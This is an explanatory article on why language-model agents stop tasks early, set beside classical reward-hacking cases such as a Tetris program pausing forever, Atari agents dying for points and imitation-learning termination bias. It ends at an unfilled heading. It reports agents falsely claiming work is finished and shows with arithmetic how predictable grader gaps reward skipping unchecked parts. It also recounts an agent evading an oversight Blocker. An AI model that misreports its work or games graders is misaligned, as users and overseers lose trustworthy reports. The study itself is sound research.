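# Premature task termination by language-model agents and classical termination exploits

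## How episodes and agent runs come to an end

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files or query a database. It reads each result and continues until it stops. Premature termination means stopping while required work is undone and could still be done, often with a closing message that the work is complete. Related behavior has been reported in older game-playing and learning programs, some of which reportedly froze a game, or died in one, because doing so helped their score. Whether the two have a common cause is an open question with practical consequences. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts stopping early and claiming to have finished among the signs that current models are not really trying to do what they should.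 If that is right, the remedy probably lies in training, but if agents merely lose track of long jobs, better memory might be enough.

A program playing the Nintendo version of Tetris stacked its pieces badly, cleared no lines, and paused the game just before the losing piece dropped, never resuming. An agent can also end its run before the work is finished. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations between developers and coding agents in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. In one, a developer wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent changed a form and the server code behind it, got the project to build, and reported "All changes are in place", but the separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still took typed text.

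The Tetris program paused its game to keep it from ending, whereas the coding agent ended its own run too soon. The pause also worked regardless of what anyone believed, while the agent's closing message was an assurance to a reader. Comparing the two cases properly requires some vocabulary, mostly from reinforcement learning.

### Episodes, and who ends them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and score. At each step the program, or agent, observes something of the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its way of choosing actions is its policy. In a language-model agent the policy is the model itself, which gives every possible next piece of text a probability. One complete attempt, from start to end, is an episode. Training nudges the policy toward a higher expected return, which is the sum of the episode's rewards, usually with later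 ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. Discounting shrinks future penalties too, so a program can increase its discounted total by delaying a loss.

An episode can stop because of the state the agent has reached or because time has run out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software library for building reinforcement-learning environments, calls the first termination and the second truncation. Termination means that the agent has succeeded or has failed beyond recovery. No reward can follow, so the learning algorithm sets the state's future value to exactly 0. After a truncation, the algorithm instead estimates the reward that would have followed. The paper gives the example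 of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If finishing the last lap terminates the episode, a car that crosses the line on course for a crash loses nothing, because the episode ends before the crash. If finishing only truncates the episode, the program learns to drive as though the race went on. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that when the task itself ends at a fixed time limit, the time remaining is part of the state, since the same position can be worth far more with five hundred moves left than with five.

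Rewards after a terminal state count as zero, so whatever the task was supposed to be, an agent scores higher by ending the episode if continuing would bring net penalties, and by continuing if it would bring net rewards.

In most classical environments, the rules determine when an episode ends. Tetris ends when the pieces reach the top, and the player has no action for declaring the game finished. To end such an episode early, a program has to reach a state that the rules count as an ending, such as the death of its character. Pausing the game is a different kind of loophole, since it prevents the game from ever reaching the losing state. A language-model agent usually has a stop action. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which every action is either a tool call or a finish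 action, which ends the episode and returns the answer.

There are two exceptions. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes environments that return a "done" signal after each of the model's actions, much as an old game would. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts agent training with older, preference-based training, in which the episode is a single reply. The model decides how much to write in that reply, but it has no long task to abandon.

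### One run from prompt to grade

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a short run in the documentation for its coding agent. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the code and the tests. On the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it writes that the bug is gone and makes no tool call, and the run ends.

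The harness, the software that runs the model's tools and passes the results back, ended that run because the model's last reply contained no tool call. That rule doesn't depend on the test results, so the run would also have ended if the model had written the same sentence after the second turn, with three tests still failing.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works the same way. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the harness appends each tool result to the prompt and then queries the model again. A run with hundreds of tool calls can therefore fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. When the text passes a threshold, the harness compacts the earlier conversation by replacing it with a shorter version, and the run continues. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in compaction.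 An agent could then finish a smaller job than the one the user set and mistake it for the whole job.

A run may be graded after it ends. In everyday use, a person reads the closing message and perhaps tries the result. In a benchmark or a training run, a grader turns the outcome into a score, and graders differ in what they examine. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long business tasks, checks the final state of a simulated company to determine what fraction of the local goals the agent met and whether the whole delivery is acceptable. The agent's own account of its work does not affect the score. Other graders are language models that read the transcript, including the closing message.

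### What training does to the last step

A language model's behavior comes from several stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. It has no task to complete at this stage, but it learns how documents tend to end. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of learning on chosen examples, which may include transcripts of agents at work, and the model learns to imitate those transcripts, including how they end. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own runs, a grader scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

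Often the grader gives one score for the whole run. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets this out formally: the reward arrives when the interaction terminates, attached to the last token (roughly, the last word-fragment) that the agent writes, and every earlier token gets zero. The training algorithm then has to spread the credit. In the most common method, group relative policy optimization, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the model attempts the same task several times, and each run's score counts only relative to the others in its group:

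$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose two of eight runs pass with a reward of 1 and the other six fail with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing run about +1.73 and each failing run about −0.58. The update raises the probability of what the model wrote in the passing runs, including the stop action. It excludes the tool results, which the model did not write.

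If one of the two passing runs was unfinished and the grader missed it, that run still gets +1.73, and so does its false completion report (a statement that the task is done when it is not). If all eight runs fail, every score equals the mean, the numerators are all zero, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. A run that quit after two minutes gets the same result as one that kept working for three hours. So this kind of all-or-nothing reward doesn't train the model to keep going on tasks beyond its ability.

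### Four ways a run ends short

An agent can leave a task unfinished because it declares the task done, gives up, hands the task back with a question, or reaches a limit that ends the run. Only the first three are choices, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from counting all four together.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, contains a starker declaration than the one in the dropdown case. A developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten items were in place. The developer's next message was an error showing that the database lacked a column the feature needed. The paper lists the cause as "Cannot Determine", which seems right, because the agent could have either skipped the check or done it and got it wrong.

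An agent that gives up stops and admits that the work is incomplete. It has still stopped early if it could have continued, but it misleads nobody. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark where coding agents build or improve other agents, reviewers compared the builders' final reports with the record of what they had done. They counted a report as unsupported only if the record contradicted it. Nine reports were unsupported, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure were unsupported. The sample is small, and this criterion would miss vaguer overstatements, but the result is a reason not to treat every early stop as a false report.

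Premature termination is harder to spot when the agent hands the job back to the user. Bolin notes that the closing message may be a follow-up question, and a question without a tool call ends the turn just as a claim of success does. Sometimes the request is ambiguous and the agent is right to ask, but if no one is there to answer, the work remains unfinished.

In a cut-off, something outside the agent ends the run. With a cap of two turns, Anthropic's example run would have stopped before the edit, and the unfixed tests would not have been evidence of the model's readiness to quit. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that pursue patients' cases, separates runs where the agent called finish with required work unfinished from runs that used all 150 permitted actions. A higher limit might help the runs that reached it, but would probably do little for those the agent ended early. *NL2Repo-Bench*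 (2025), where agents write a whole code repository, defines "early termination" as a finish call within 100 turns and "non-finish" as no finish call at all. The first definition is rough because, as worded, it would also count an agent that finished the whole job in 80 turns.

To call a stop early, one also has to know that the agent could still have done the work. Liu and colleagues partly establish this by first running a rule-based reference solution through each task. They then allow the agent as many tool calls as the reference needed, plus half the number of calls the reference used for actual business operations. An agent that quits with most of these calls unused did not stop for lack of calls, but it may have run short of context, a separate limit that could also explain the stop.

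An agent that stops voluntarily may have misjudged its progress rather than chosen to skip work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, attributes many voluntary early exits to weak self-checking. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in simulated surroundings, measures how often an agent reports completion when the goal is unmet and how often it fails to report completion when the goal is met. An agent that leans toward stopping should have a high first rate and a low second rate. If both are high, it is more likely that the agent cannot tell whether it has finished.

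### Four questions to put to each case

For a game program, one can often check in the code whether ending or stalling raised the recorded reward, meaning the number the program actually received, whatever its designers intended. The dropdown agent was working for a customer, and its conversation contains no reward. Any reward that shaped it came earlier, in training that outsiders mostly cannot inspect.

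A behaviour can earn reward without having been learned or selected through that reward. The Tetris program selected its pause by searching through possible button presses and keeping those that scored well by its own measure of progress. It did not learn to pause over thousands of games. A language model might have picked up its way of ending tasks from pretraining text, and reinforcement learning might since have strengthened it, weakened it or left it unchanged.

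The most informative of the four questions is whether the behaviour changes when the incentive changes, because answering it requires an intervention. This could mean removing the penalty for long runs or giving unfinished work a score of zero, then retraining the model and comparing the results. A negative result does not always rule out the original reward as the cause. If the scoring changes only after training has finished, the behaviour may stay the same because the model has already learned it.

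Pausing Tetris benefits an agent whether or not a grader believes the work is done, but a false claim such as "All changes are in place" helps only if the grader accepts it. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits stated success rewards the report rather than the work. They point to Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model that simulates tool outputs learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from the judge without improving its accuracy. The same paper cites an experiment on a different benchmark in which the judge was harder to fool. Fixed, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons against GPT-4's answers, although more elaborate attacks on the judge did better. Where the grader inspects only the final state, as in *SkillHorizon*, a false claim earns nothing, so an agent that makes one is either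 mistaken or repeating a habit it picked up elsewhere.

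## When ending a run early earns more reward: theory and direct tests

Anyone who knows the rewards can work out whether an early stop pays. At each point in a run the agent can end it or go on, and ending is better when

$$r_{\text{end}} > \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The left side is the reward for ending now, with no future term because the run is over. On the right, $r$ is the reward for the next step, $s'$ is the state that step leads to, and $V(s')$ is the return the agent can expect from there. Training that favors higher returns pushes the agent's policy toward whichever side is larger, so the agent doesn't need to do the calculation itself.

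If an agent loses 1 point at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, its return from living forever is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If the penalty for dying is only 10 points, the agent does better to die at once. If there is also a prize worth 50 points, the agent should walk to it when it is at most 50 steps away, and should still die at once when it is further away.

Now suppose steps carry no penalty, losing gives a reward of −1, and the player can pause forever. If a loss is certain, playing on has a negative value, however far off the loss is, and pausing forever has a value of 0, so pausing is better. If the player could also win, for a reward of +1, then without discounting, pausing would be better only while the chance of winning was below one half.

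Both results depend on the sign of the rewards still to come, which a designer can accidentally flip. Adding 2 to the reward for every step in the first game changes the value of surviving from −100 to +100, which makes dying a bad choice. The added constant can change the best policy because the agent influences how long the episode lasts. If all episodes had the same length, it would raise every return equally and leave the best policy unchanged.

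### The textbook grid world

Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook has a standard example of this, a small grid where changing only the step reward changes the best policy. In the version in Gao's *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (2021), a robot starts in the top left corner of a grid with three rows and four columns. The grid has an exit worth +1 in the bottom right corner, an exit worth −1 just above it, and a wall in the middle. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Rewards are not discounted.

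With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the robot takes the safer route, going back along the top row and around the wall even from the square directly above the bad exit. With a penalty of 0.2, it takes the shortest route to the good exit and accepts the risk of slipping into the bad one. When the penalty is close to zero, it walks into a wall repeatedly to avoid that risk, and when each step earns a positive reward, it avoids both exits indefinitely.

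If the penalty per step is large enough, the robot heads for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1. Gao puts the threshold at a step reward of −1.6284. Gao's one exception is the square just left of the bad exit, where the robot still goes down toward the good one.

The figure is slightly off. The textbook chapter, *Making Complex Decisions*, sets these thresholds as an exercise, with the hint that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the step reward. We can use this to compare going down with going right from the square beside the bad exit. A robot that goes down takes 2.33 moves on average and leaves through exits worth an average of +0.75. A robot that goes right takes an average of 1.38 moves and leaves through exits worth an average of −0.82. Going right therefore gives up 1.57 points to save 0.95 of a move, so it is better once each move subtracts more than about 1.65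 points. Without rounding, the threshold is a step reward of −1.6497. Below it, the robot heads for the nearest exit from every square, and Gao's exception holds only in the narrow band between the two figures.

A difference in how the step cost is counted can't explain the gap. *MDP*, Hahsler's worked example of the same grid in code, doesn't apply the step cost to the final move into an exit. This raises the value of the starting square from Gao's 0.705 to 0.745, exactly one step cost, but it raises the value of every other square by the same amount and changes no threshold.

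These thresholds also apply only to a robot that already knows the best route. Hahsler ran a randomly chosen policy with the ordinary step penalty of 0.04, and in all 1,000 simulated episodes it wandered until the 100-move limit and scored −4. Walking straight into the bad exit would have scored slightly below −1. So for a robot that can't find the good exit, quitting earns more reward even at a step penalty about forty times smaller than the textbook threshold. The value of continuing depends on the agent's skill, which may be very poor early in training or on a task that is too hard.

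### Termination bias in imitation learning

Some imitation learning methods have created the same incentive as the grid's deliberate step cost, without their designers noticing. Imitation learning trains a policy from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. In the adversarial version, a second program called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that each individual step came from the expert, and the policy earns more reward for steps with a higher $D$.

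Two common formulas turn $D$ into a reward: $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive. As Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, the usual algorithms implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. Whatever the expert demonstrated, the agent therefore gains by staying in the episode under the first formula, where zero is the worst possible reward, and by leaving under the second, where zero is the best.

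Kostrikov and colleagues work through a case with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives the backward step a reward of about 0, since the expert never makes it. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of each policy's moves, so $D$ is 1/2 and the reward is about 0.30. (The example uses base-10 logarithms, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The final step makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the other policy's, so $D$ is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.48. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns

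$$0.30 + 0.99 \times 0.48 \approx 0.77$$

and the route with the loop earns

$$0.30 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.30 + 0.99^3 \times 0.48 \approx 1.06$$

The imitator does better by dawdling than by copying the expert exactly.

One might expect heavier discounting to cure this, since it makes later rewards worth less. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated how heavy it would have to be. They assume a perfect discriminator that pays $R$ for each expert action and 0 for anything else. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect $R$, or it can alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one, collecting $R$ every second step. Looping is at least as good when

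$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \geq 1$$

which holds for any discount factor above about 0.618. At the usual 0.99, the loop is worth nearly 50 times as much as finishing.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to add a state for "the episode is over" and let the discriminator learn its reward, as it does for any other state, instead of treating it as zero. Ending can then earn reward as expert behavior if the expert's demonstrations end. Jena and colleagues object that a single "over" state can't distinguish good endings from bad ones. They tested this in small grid worlds where an episode could end in several ways. In one, the agent had to open the red one of four doors, but opening any door ended the episode. In another, it had to cross a room with lava along the walls, and touching the lava also ended the episode. Both the learned-ending method and the negative formula settled on inferior policies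 in worlds where an episode could end the wrong way. Each result averages only three training runs.

Their own proposal is a reward that can take either sign, $\log D - \log(1-D)$. They prove that with a perfect discriminator it favors neither looping nor quitting. But a real discriminator is least balanced at the start of training, when it can easily tell a beginner from an expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that most rewards are then negative, even though this same formula allows both signs, and that agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

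### Tests that isolate the ending

Kostrikov and colleagues showed termination bias more directly by removing everything else from the reward. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. They replaced the trained discriminator with a fixed one that output 0.5 for every step, so under the positive formula each step earned the same small reward whatever the robot did. The policy reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, and outscored a policy trained to copy the expert directly. Because Hopper rewards staying upright, a bias toward long episodes could be mistaken for skill.

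The same bias causes failure in a task that should end quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible. The positive formula with no special treatment of endings completely failed to reproduce the human demonstrators' behavior, even with 600 demonstrations. The version that learned a reward for the ending succeeded.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from people, includes two tasks that reduce the problem to three states. The agent either alternates between the first two states until time runs out at ten steps, or moves from the second into a terminal state, which ends the episode. Every state gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. An algorithm that always stays or always leaves will therefore pass one task and fail the other.

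Three public implementations of the same adversarial method were given optimal demonstrations for each task, and each implementation was trained 15 times. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third had the opposite bias, matching the expert on EarlyTerm− and doing worse than random on EarlyTerm+. Although the demonstrations always showed the right behavior, the sign of the learned reward outweighed them. A user could not have predicted the direction of the bias from the method's name alone.

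Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns a reward from comparisons between short clips of behavior. Its performance ranged from expert to random across training runs. The clips all had the same length, and the software ignored whether a clip led to the end of an episode. In these tasks that made every clip look equally good, so the agent learned nothing from the comparisons and kept its randomly initialized reward function. That function favored ending the episode in some runs and continuing it in others, and training never corrected this.

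The best evidence that the incentive causes the behavior comes from experiments that change the incentive but not the task. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* (Kobayashi, 2023) trained controllers for the same simulated machines with the reward shifted by a constant to be either always positive or always negative. One task was to keep a double pendulum balanced. Under negative rewards, letting the pendulum fall was the quickest way to stop losing points. With the usual assumption of zero value after the end, one learning algorithm averaged 8,662 points under positive rewards and 35.5 under negative ones, and a second scored 5,501 and 35.6.

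Kobayashi then changed the assumption about endings to make the algorithm underrate the state after the end. Under the same negative rewards, the two algorithms averaged 8,132 and 6,020. Each figure covers 12 trained models, and the difference is far too large to be noise. Results were mixed for a second machine, an arm that reaches for a target. Positive rewards did more harm in one simulator and negative rewards did more in the other, so the sign of the reward doesn't predict the damage on every task.

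### Survival bonuses and time limits

Designers sometimes add a positive bias deliberately. Many simulated walking tasks pay a survival bonus, a small reward for each step on which the robot hasn't fallen, because a robot that falls at once learns little about walking. But an agent can learn to collect the bonus instead of walking. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, some undiscounted agents that couldn't observe the remaining time learned to stay in one place and collect at least the bonus.

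A time limit can make doing nothing the right choice. The same paper describes a grid in which each move gives a reward of -1, standing still gives 0, and reaching one of the two goals gives 50 or 20. Episodes last three steps. An agent that knows how much time is left goes for a goal if it can reach one in time, and otherwise stands still. In another test, a Hopper agent trained to travel as far as possible in a fixed time learned to throw itself forward at the very end, which the paper calls a "photo finish". The fall would lose the agent later rewards in a longer run, but here the episode was already ending.

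### What a length penalty pays for

Language-model training has its own version of the step cost. Long outputs are expensive, so developers sometimes reduce the reward for them. Whether this encourages an agent to abandon its task depends on how the penalty enters the formula. One form that researchers have used in training multiplies accuracy by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$R = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z))$$

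Here $z$ is the standardized length, the number of standard deviations by which an output is longer than average. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 when $z$ is 0. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct answer of average length earns 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. A correct answer one standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, because $\sigma(-1)$ is about 0.27. The model therefore breaks even if shortening its answers by one standard deviation lowers its accuracy by about 10% in relative terms, since 0.80 / 0.89 is about 0.90.

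The length penalty discourages checking when the model is already fairly confident, which is bad if its confidence is misplaced. Suppose an agent's answer is 90% likely to be right and its output is one standard deviation shorter than average. Stopping there gives an expected reward of 0.803. If a further check would bring the output up to average length, the agent could earn at most 0.80, even if the check made the answer certain. An agent that is 60% sure at the same length still gains by checking if that raises its chance of being right to 68% or more.

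The formula doesn't reward giving up, though, because a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. An agent with even a 1% chance of success has a higher expected reward if it keeps trying than if it submits an answer it knows is wrong.

A penalty subtracted from the reward works differently. Suppose success earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that needs 40 more steps should continue only if its chance of success is above 40%. At 30%, continuing has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, while quitting earns 0. The dying game-player faces the same calculation, except that its choice depends on the distance to the prize instead of the chance of success.

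The difference also shows up under group relative policy optimization. Suppose a group of eight attempts at one task all fail, four after 10 steps and four after 50. Under the multiplying penalty, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Under the subtracting penalty, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.5. Their mean is −0.3 and their standard deviation is 0.2, so each short failure gets an advantage of +1 and each long failure gets −1. The update then makes quick failure more likely. A training set with many tasks the model can't solve would contain many such groups.

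### Unchecked parts and full context windows

A grader that checks only part of a job can also help make ending a run early the higher-reward choice. Suppose a job has ten parts, and the grader always checks the same six and passes the run if all six are done. Without a length penalty, doing only those six earns the same reward as doing all ten. But if a pass earns 1 and each part takes five steps at a penalty of 0.01 per step, doing six parts earns 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 and doing all ten earns 0.50. Even a weak penalty favors skipping the four unchecked parts, because completing them adds no reward. The model needs no information about how the grader works. Over many runs, those that happened to skip the unchecked parts score higher, and training reinforces whatever they had in common.

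If the grader picks six parts at random each time, the result reverses. A run that leaves out one part passes only when that part is among the four the grader ignores, which happens 40% of the time. A run that leaves out four parts passes once in 210 tries. Skipping one part now saves 0.05 but lowers the expected reward by 0.60. Incomplete checking therefore rewards unfinished work only when the gaps are predictable. Such gaps seem likely in practice, since some requirements are harder to test than others.

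A limited context window can give an agent reason to stop early even when the reward has no length penalty. Suppose the agent gets 0.1 for each finished part but loses everything if the run overflows its context before it submits the work. With seven parts done, it can stop and receive 0.7. Trying for an eighth is worthwhile only if $(1-h) \times 0.8 > 0.7$, where $h$ is the chance of overflowing during the attempt, so $h$ must be below 12.5%. With one part done, the agent could accept any risk below 50%. The acceptable risk shrinks as the agent finishes more parts, while the actual risk grows as the window fills, so the incentive to stop is stronger late in a long run, when most of the work is done.

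That conclusion depends on partial credit. If unfinished work earns 0, the agent should keep going however full the context window is. The incentive to stop returns if the grader sometimes accepts unfinished work. If it does so 30% of the time, stopping has an expected reward of 0.3, and continuing is worse once the chance of overflow exceeds 70%. If the harness compacts the conversation instead of ending the run, overflow no longer destroys all the work, and the incentive to stop early is only as large as the reward lost to compaction.

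### Early stopping with no incentive at all

None of this arithmetic is needed to produce agents that stop early. Suppose an agent reaches 50 points in a long job at which it considers whether the work is complete. At each one it has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance of getting past all 50 is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so 64% of runs end early. Nothing in the example rewards stopping, and the agent's judgment is right 98% of the time.

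Failing to notice that a task is finished does far less harm than stopping too early. The agent takes another step and can then stop, whereas in most harnesses it cannot resume after stopping. An agent that misses completion 2% of the time wastes about 0.02 steps per run on average, and one that misses it half the time wastes only one step.

The share of runs that end early also rises steeply with task length. At the same 2% error rate, 18% of runs with 10 decision points would end early, compared with 98% of runs with 200, so short tasks would hardly reveal the problem. To keep early endings below 5% for runs with 50 decision points, the agent could be wrong only about once in a thousand decisions.

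The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which probably overstates the effect. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may make the same mistake at every point, while one that reads them correctly may never make it. In the extreme case, where 2% of runs contain a lasting misunderstanding and the rest contain none, only 2% end early. The rate for real agents presumably falls between 2% and the calculated figure.

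An agent that is equally unreliable at judging when to stop and when to continue will still produce many runs that end too soon and almost none that never end, so the imbalance doesn't show that the agent is biased toward stopping. To test for a bias, an experimenter would have to compare the agent's error rates at individual decisions, or change the reward and see whether those rates change.

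## Reported cases from game-playing and evolved programs

Programs have also found incentives like these outside deliberate tests. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind keeps a list of such incidents under the heading of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behavior that meets the literal terms of an objective but misses the intended outcome. The post that introduced the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits it to clear hacks and excludes merely poor solutions.

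The list is more useful for finding cases than for documenting them. It has grown to more than sixty entries, many taken from earlier lists, and most describe the behavior in a sentence or two. It has no column for the kind of program involved or the number of runs. Short retellings also tend to leave out whether the episode actually ended, which matters a great deal here.

### Preventing an ending: Tetris

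*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes the Tetris pause as one result of a system for automating old Nintendo games. It appeared at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but the work was real, and the code and videos are online.

The system was not given the rules of Tetris or rewarded for its score. It inferred an objective from a short recording of Murphy playing. The console has 2,048 bytes of general working memory, where fixed locations hold values such as the score or the number of lives. The system assumes that winning always means some value goes up. A first program searches the recording for lists of memory locations whose values never decrease when compared in order, as a dictionary compares words letter by letter. In Super Mario Bros., the world number followed by the level number makes a good list. Going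 from level 4 of world 1 to level 1 of world 2 counts as an increase because the world number comes first. The program collects many such lists from all or parts of the recording and gives the most weight to those that start low and finish high.

Many values in a console's memory increase even when the player isn't winning. Some of the objectives learned for Tetris increase smoothly from start to finish and appear to count the frames drawn so far. Others jump when a piece lands, probably because landing a piece earns a few points. This may be why the program stacked pieces badly, since dropping a piece quickly counted as progress even if it fit poorly.

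A second program chooses which buttons to press. It keeps 40 candidate futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting 50 to 800 frames (roughly 1 to 13 seconds) and built mostly from ten-frame snippets of the human's play. For each decision, it tries the first ten frames (a sixth of a second) of every future in an emulator, a software copy of the console that it can rewind. From each resulting position, it plays out all 40 futures, for up to 1,600 simulated continuations. It commits to the ten frames with the best prospects, replaces the worst futures and starts again.

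The score for a move counts only the continuations that raise the objectives, so it can't fall below zero. Losing the game therefore carries no penalty of its own and scores poorly only because no continuation after it raises the objectives.

Murphy suggests that a paused game of Bubble Bobble probably registers as modest progress, because values such as the position in the background music keep advancing. Murphy gives no reason for the Tetris pause, but the same explanation fits. With the stack at the top of the screen, dropping the next piece ended the game, while pausing probably kept some counters advancing. The pause therefore probably scored slightly more than zero, not exactly zero as in the simplified calculation.

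The pause also depended on the recorded snippets happening to include the start button, which is needed to get through the Tetris menus but pauses the game during play. Murphy reports on all seven games tried and mentions pausing in two, Tetris and Bubble Bobble, which are also the two for which the paper mentions start-button snippets. The Tetris result comes from a single run, the first.

In Bubble Bobble, pausing helped the program. On its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, while the search discarded bad futures and generated new ones. It then unpaused with a promising one and quickly killed three monsters. In Tetris, the search found no such future, and the game stayed paused.

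A milder form of the problem had appeared during development. Sequences that pressed no buttons sometimes crowded out the others, because waiting also advances the counters. Murphy capped the weight any one sequence could gain, which kept waiting from dominating but left the counters in the objective.

### Dying for a gain: Road Runner and Q\*bert

Reinforcement-learning agents playing the Atari game Road Runner have learned to lose lives on Level 1 to earn more points. The player scores by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote, who is always in pursuit. Dying at a precise moment makes the agent repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2 because Level 2 takes a long time to master. Earlier work had shown this behavior before Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used the game in *Trial without Error* to study whether human oversight can keep a learning agent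 from ever making certain mistakes. They chose losing a life on Level 1 as the mistake to prevent, which the agent can easily avoid by running away.

Krakovna's list gives a different explanation, that the agent dies at the end of Level 1 to avoid losing on Level 2. But the paper describes only lower earnings on Level 2, not losses. Any ending would have been enough to avoid losses, but this agent needed a death that returned it to a point in the game where it could earn more.

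The case is better evidence than most because Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the behavior and it returned. A person oversaw the agent for the first four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to cost a life. The team then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and take over. At first the agent rarely died. After 16 million frames of training, it died almost as often as an agent with no oversight, which died about once every 200 frames. The Blocker still prevented the usual version of the exploit, but the agent had found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker apparently did not classify that position as dangerous.

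Saunders and colleagues did not count a few earlier spikes in the death rate as the exploit, because the agent's reward fell during them. They later spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from one death per 500 frames to one per 10,000.

A comparison agent in the same experiments kept dying on Level 1 with no incentive to do so, which shows why the score matters. Nobody blocked its actions, but each death there brought a penalty larger than anything it could earn in an episode. At times it got stuck in a policy of dying quickly. In Pong, a simpler game where penalized mistakes also persisted, the team traced them to forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid a mistake stops encountering the penalty, and further training can then erase what it learned.

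In Q\*bert, enemies chase the player, who hops around a pyramid of platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents to play it with an evolution strategy, a method that doesn't need to assign credit to individual moves. In each round, the computer made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, let each play one game, and combined the 50 best into the network for the next round. One resulting agent collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent points. According to the paper, the agent lost a life but gained enough points to win an extra one, and it kept repeating the cycle.

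*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, gave a second account a month later. In this version, the game fails to count the jump as a lost life because of a known bug. The two accounts can't both be right about the same jump. The later one reads like a correction, but neither paper reports the number of lives on the screen. Krakovna's list follows the earlier version.

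Either way, the points counted and the death did not end the episode. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let each episode span several lives so that agents could learn strategies that extended across them. If they had ended it at the first death, as some researchers do when training Atari agents, the cycle could not have started. Instead, the agent could repeat the cycle, deaths included, and keep the game going until the limit of 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes of play.

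Murphy's program also let its character die when death carried little penalty. In Bubble Bobble it wasted lives early on, apparently because a death moved the character quickly to its starting corner. In Super Mario Bros. it completed a level that had taken weeks of work, then jumped into the first small pit of the next one. The suggested explanation is that a death set Mario back by only one screen, the objective didn't include lives, and the other possible futures led to no progress.

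None of these deaths is strictly a case of early termination. When a death returns the player to the same game, it is an ordinary move with an unusual drawback and benefit, and the learning algorithm can credit it with the points that follow. The formula for ending a run does not apply to such a death.

### Ending the episode: the wolf and the crashed opponents

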